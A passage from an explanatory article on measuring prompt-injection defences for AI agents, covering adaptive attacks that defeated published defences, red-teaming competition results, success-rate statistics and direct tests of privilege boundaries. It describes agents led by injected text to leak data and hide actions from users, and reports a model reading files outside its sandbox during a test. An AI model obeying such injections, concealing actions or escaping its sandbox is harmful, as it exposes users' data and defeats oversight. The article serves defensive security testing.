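That average doesn't apply to a targeted attack, where the attacker can test injections on the same commercial model before sending one. Because thousands of companies use the same few models, an injection that works on one company's assistant may work on many others. The Hacker News (2025) reported Google's warning that attacks which adapt to a defence can make basic protections ineffective. Independent researchers have used adaptive attacks to break many of these defences.

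ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that a well-trained model, injection detectors and auto mode together reduce attack success to "~0". That may be accurate for the attacks Anthropic tried. OpenAI was more cautious when it gave its Atlas browser an adversarially trained model in December 2025, warning that the threat was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

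Dana's company should choose a model with good results and switch on the filters that come with it. It should still set the assistant's permissions as though an injection will eventually get through. If the company let the assistant email contracts to anyone because the model had a better score, one successful injection could do more harm than the improved training had prevented.

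## Testing whether the defences hold

An attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the defence. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 5 across 40 coding scenarios. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 90.93 per cent of attempts on the same scenarios.

Tests like these measure how hard it is to fool a model, not whether a privilege boundary holds. An operator can test the boundary without fooling a model, by making the forbidden tool calls directly.

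### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a set of known attacks against it. Anyone can repeat the test, and every model faces the same attacks. But because the attacks are fixed, developers can train on them or on similar ones. Real attackers also change their wording when an attack fails, which a fixed set doesn't test.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces an open-weight model called Beam, describes a test of 11 models on 949 pairings of user and injection tasks from AgentDojo, using one attack with the same wording throughout. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never carried out the attacker's goal, while Beam did in 3.1 per cent of cases. A short policy in the prompt telling the agent to ignore instructions in tool results cut Beam's rate to 0.3 per cent. Reflection AI warns that a score of zero means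 only that this attack didn't work in these cases.

In a separate test, Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made up to 200 attempts per scenario against Beam. Individual injections rarely worked, but Reflection AI reports that for injection and several other kinds of attack, a persistent search could still find an attack that succeeded in most scenarios.

Fixed attack sets also become less informative over time. In 2026 Anthropic stopped reporting results on a benchmark built from a 2025 public competition because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Opus 5's Gray Swan scores come from the replacement, which uses 1,130 attacks from a competition held in early 2026. Anthropic chose attacks that worked on many models, which makes the set harder than most, but nobody had adapted them to Opus 5.

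### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence and revised after each failure. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

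All the attacks worked in rounds. The attacker proposed some texts, scored how close each came to the goal, kept the promising ones and used them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internals which changes to a text would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successful ones.
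- Search methods have a language model produce variations on the best texts so far.
- Human attackers took part through an online competition with more than 500 participants.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| Wording or markers in the prompt | RPO (against jailbreaks) | 96% to 98% |
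| Training on examples of attacks | StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100% and 96% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| A check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% once the attacker knew the design |

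Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, compared with 96 per cent in Nasr and colleagues' test. Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1 per cent when they used the same fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Human testers found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting.

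Data Sentinel's developers had already tried some adaptive attacks and reported that it detected nearly all of them. An evaluation can therefore include adaptive attacks and still be too weak. Tramer, Carlini and colleagues had found the same problem in an older field, where attackers alter an input to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), they got past 13 defences whose developers had all attempted adaptive tests.

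The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the search attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which a stranger emailing Dana's assistant wouldn't normally see. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also tested each defence on the benchmarks that suited it, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences.

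On a subset of the scenarios, the human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while the search method succeeded in 69 per cent. GPT-Red's results against human testers suggest that people may have since lost that lead.

None of the 12 defences is a privilege boundary, so the results are not evidence against limits on tools or designs such as CaMeL. The results also don't apply directly to the newest models. The trained defences learned from attacks prepared in advance, whereas OpenAI now generates new attacks during training, an approach Nasr and colleagues considered more promising.

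Anthropic's two tests on the 40 coding scenarios are better evidence about recent models. Gray Swan trained the first Shade attacker on these scenarios using earlier Claude models, and trained the second, stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. Both attackers had 200 attempts per scenario. The results below are for models with extended thinking switched on. "Probes" are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

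| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker, probes on: attempts | Stronger attacker, probes on: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
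| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

These rates describe whole systems, because a separate safety classifier hands some requests to an older Claude model. The stronger attacker succeeded against the Fable 5.1 system only when the older model handled the request. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Some attacks did succeed against Opus 5 and Fable 5 themselves. For an operator, the rate for the whole system matters more, because a successful attack does the same harm whichever model handled the request.

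Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That objection is fair for an unprepared attacker but weaker for one who practises on the same product first.

### What the public competitions found

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, explains that it supports public red-teaming contests because they are closer to real attacks than a fixed benchmark is. Real attackers keep finding new methods and tailoring them to their targets.

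Gray Swan ran a large competition with the UK AI Security Institute in spring 2025. Gray Swan (2025) published the main totals, The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives the number of participants, and Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, gives the range between models. A second competition followed in late 2025, with CAISI and several AI developers also involved. Dziemian and colleagues published its results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

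| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Success per attempt, all models | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Success per attempt, lowest and highest model | 1.47% and 6.49% | 0.5% and 8.5% |

The overall rates are similar, but the competitions measured different things. The first included attacks by the assistant's own user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives the example of a user who got an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. The second covered only indirect injection, and in most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer.

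In the second competition, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, a 17-fold difference in success rate. The gap was much smaller by scenario, with attackers breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer, and Dziemian and colleagues found that model family mattered more than capability. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures are more useful for showing how widely models can differ than for choosing one.

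Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Unlike most attackers, participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But the agent had only one turn, so they could not build on its reply. The success rates may therefore overstate the risk from a stranger's single email and understate the risk from an attacker who can exchange several messages with the agent.

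Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks transferred between models by running 2,679 successful attacks against every model in the competition. Only 2.5 per cent worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B. The 44 attacks in the set that had originally broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model, while none of those that had originally broken Qwen worked on Opus 4.5.

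A company that tests its assistant with attacks collected from a weaker model will therefore learn very little. Companies also have reason not to rely on a second model as a guard, even one from another developer, because the same attack may work on both. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks in the earlier competition transferred between models.

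The result was very different in a smaller public challenge, where Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded, although the assistant's main protection was a few rules in its prompt. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which had done much worse in Anthropic's test of operating a computer through its screen.

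Willison took the result as a sign that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) thinks that a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with an assistant is more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

### How to read an attack success rate

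The summary of Zou's talk gives a success rate of 100 per cent and also one violation in every 25 chats. Both can be true, because the first figure is presumably the share of agents that failed at least once, while the second counts individual chats.

The earlier calculation for 100 malicious emails works for any number of attempts. If each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

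1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, it takes 1,000 emails to reach the same level, which may not be many for an attacker who can send them automatically.

Real attempts aren't independent, and scenarios differ in difficulty. The next table compares the formula's predictions with measured results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the others from Anthropic's two system cards.

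| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, first attacker | 2.68% | 200 | Over 99% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.18% | 200 | 30% | 7% |

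The measured rate is lower every time because successes cluster, as they seemed to in Opus 5's Gray Swan results. In the last row, all five successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was 5 in 200, or 2.5 per cent. That is 14 times the average. An operator should therefore ask for results by scenario and look at the worst ones.

A defence can also lower the share of attempts that succeed without lowering the share of scenarios the attacker eventually breaks. Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt on Opus 5 from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. The probes would therefore help against someone who can try only once, but hardly at all against someone with 200 tries.

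A score of zero needs the most care. The 3/n rule for clean samples also applies to failed attacks. It comes from finding the rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 attempts, that gives about 1 per cent. A defence could stop 300 attacks in a row and still leave an attacker a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

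By the same formula, Irarrázaval's 6,000 failures would put the rate below 0.05 per cent, and the 949 failures of the two best models in Reflection AI's test would put theirs below about 0.3 per cent. These limits apply only to more attempts of the same kind, so Reflection AI's result, which comes from using one attack 949 times, can't be extended to untried attacks. Testers should also run each attack several times, because even successful attacks often failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

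Attack success rates also depend on which safeguards were enabled. Opus 5's attack success rate of zero in the browser test was measured with auto mode on. Without safeguards, Anthropic measured a success rate of 3.70 per cent per attempt, with at least one success in 11 of 129 scenarios. A model can also have a low rate because it does very little. In Reflection AI's test, Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of 1.2 per cent, but it completed just 61 per cent of the user tasks when there was no attack.

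### A different test for a privilege boundary

A fair test of a privilege boundary assumes that the model obeys the attacker completely. The tester makes the forbidden calls directly and checks whether the software refuses them. The tester doesn't have to write an injection, and the result doesn't depend on which model the company uses.

Dana's company could do it like this:

1. Start from the map of paths and write down what must never happen, such as a contract reaching an outside address.
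2. Set up a copy of the assistant with the same permissions and settings as the live one, but with test accounts and dummy files.
3. Replace the model with a script that makes each forbidden call.
4. Check what happened at the destination. An error message is not enough, because the software may report an error after the data has left.
5. Make the calls that Dana's ordinary work requires and confirm that they still succeed.
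6. Repeat the test whenever someone changes a tool, a permission or a list of allowed destinations.

| Restriction | Call that the script makes | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Mail goes only to colleagues | Send a dummy contract to an outside test mailbox | The mailbox stays empty |
| Calendar entries have no guests | Add an entry with an outside guest | The guest receives no invitation |
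| Web pages come only from stored copies | Fetch a page from a test server that the company owns | The server records no request |
| Answers contain no images or links | Show an answer with an image from the test server | The server records no request in any program that displays the answer |
| The morning summary can't search files | Search for a contract during a summary | The policy refuses, and the log records the refusal |

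Repeating the same test matters much less here, because software that applies fixed rules should return the same result for the same call every time. Testers should try different calls instead. A forbidden call that gets through is a fault to repair, even if 99 others were blocked.

The hard part is thinking of the right calls to test. Claude Cowork's original proxy would have passed a test that tried only unapproved servers, even though it let files reach a stranger's account on an approved server. The script should also try to misuse permitted destinations and to reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. A solver such as Progent's can compare every call that two policies allow, but it can't find a route that bypasses the policy altogether.

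A direct test isn't enough when a language model decides whether to allow a call. The company should test that model with an adaptive attacker, as it would test a filter. A direct test also can't show whether an email could cause Dana to get a false answer, because giving one involves no forbidden call.

### How much evidence of this second kind exists

The clearest published examples are Alhindi's scripted attacks on the seL4 kernel and the tests in *Bounded Agents* and *Sapien*, all of which are small and come from research prototypes. All three used benchmark tasks, for which the researchers knew both the legitimate calls and the attacker's goal. They show that such a test is practical, but not whether companies have configured their own systems correctly.

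The evidence from released products is mostly reports of individual flaws. Manifold Security's work on Claude for Chrome comes closest to a direct test, because its forged request didn't depend on fooling the model. But it found one failed check in one product, which doesn't show how often such checks fail.

Other researchers have exposed missing boundaries while attacking products through the model. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes a test in which Mozilla Tabstack, a cloud-based web agent, was supposed to summarise a page. Instructions on the page made it enter the conversation history into an attacker-controlled form and submit it. Summarising a page doesn't require submitting forms, so a direct test could have found the problem without an injection. Brave also got Cotypist, a writing assistant that runs on the user's own computer,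 to include login details in its suggestions, so running a model locally evidently doesn't provide a boundary by itself.

Boundaries can also fail without an attacker. Anthropic reports that an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox during a test, then found that Fable 5 had exploited the same weakness. Anthropic's own evaluations had missed this, but a script that tried to read those files beforehand might have caught it.

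None of these cases shows what share of production systems would block the forbidden tool calls. Companies may well check this in private penetration tests, which they don't have to publish. Reflection AI and other developers are sponsoring a three-week bug bounty, run by Gray Swan, for indirect injections against production agent software, which should provide more realistic evidence than a benchmark. But if participants have to attack through the model, a failed attack won't show whether the model ignored the instruction or the software blocked the action. To tell which happened, the organisers would have to let participants make the tool calls themselves.
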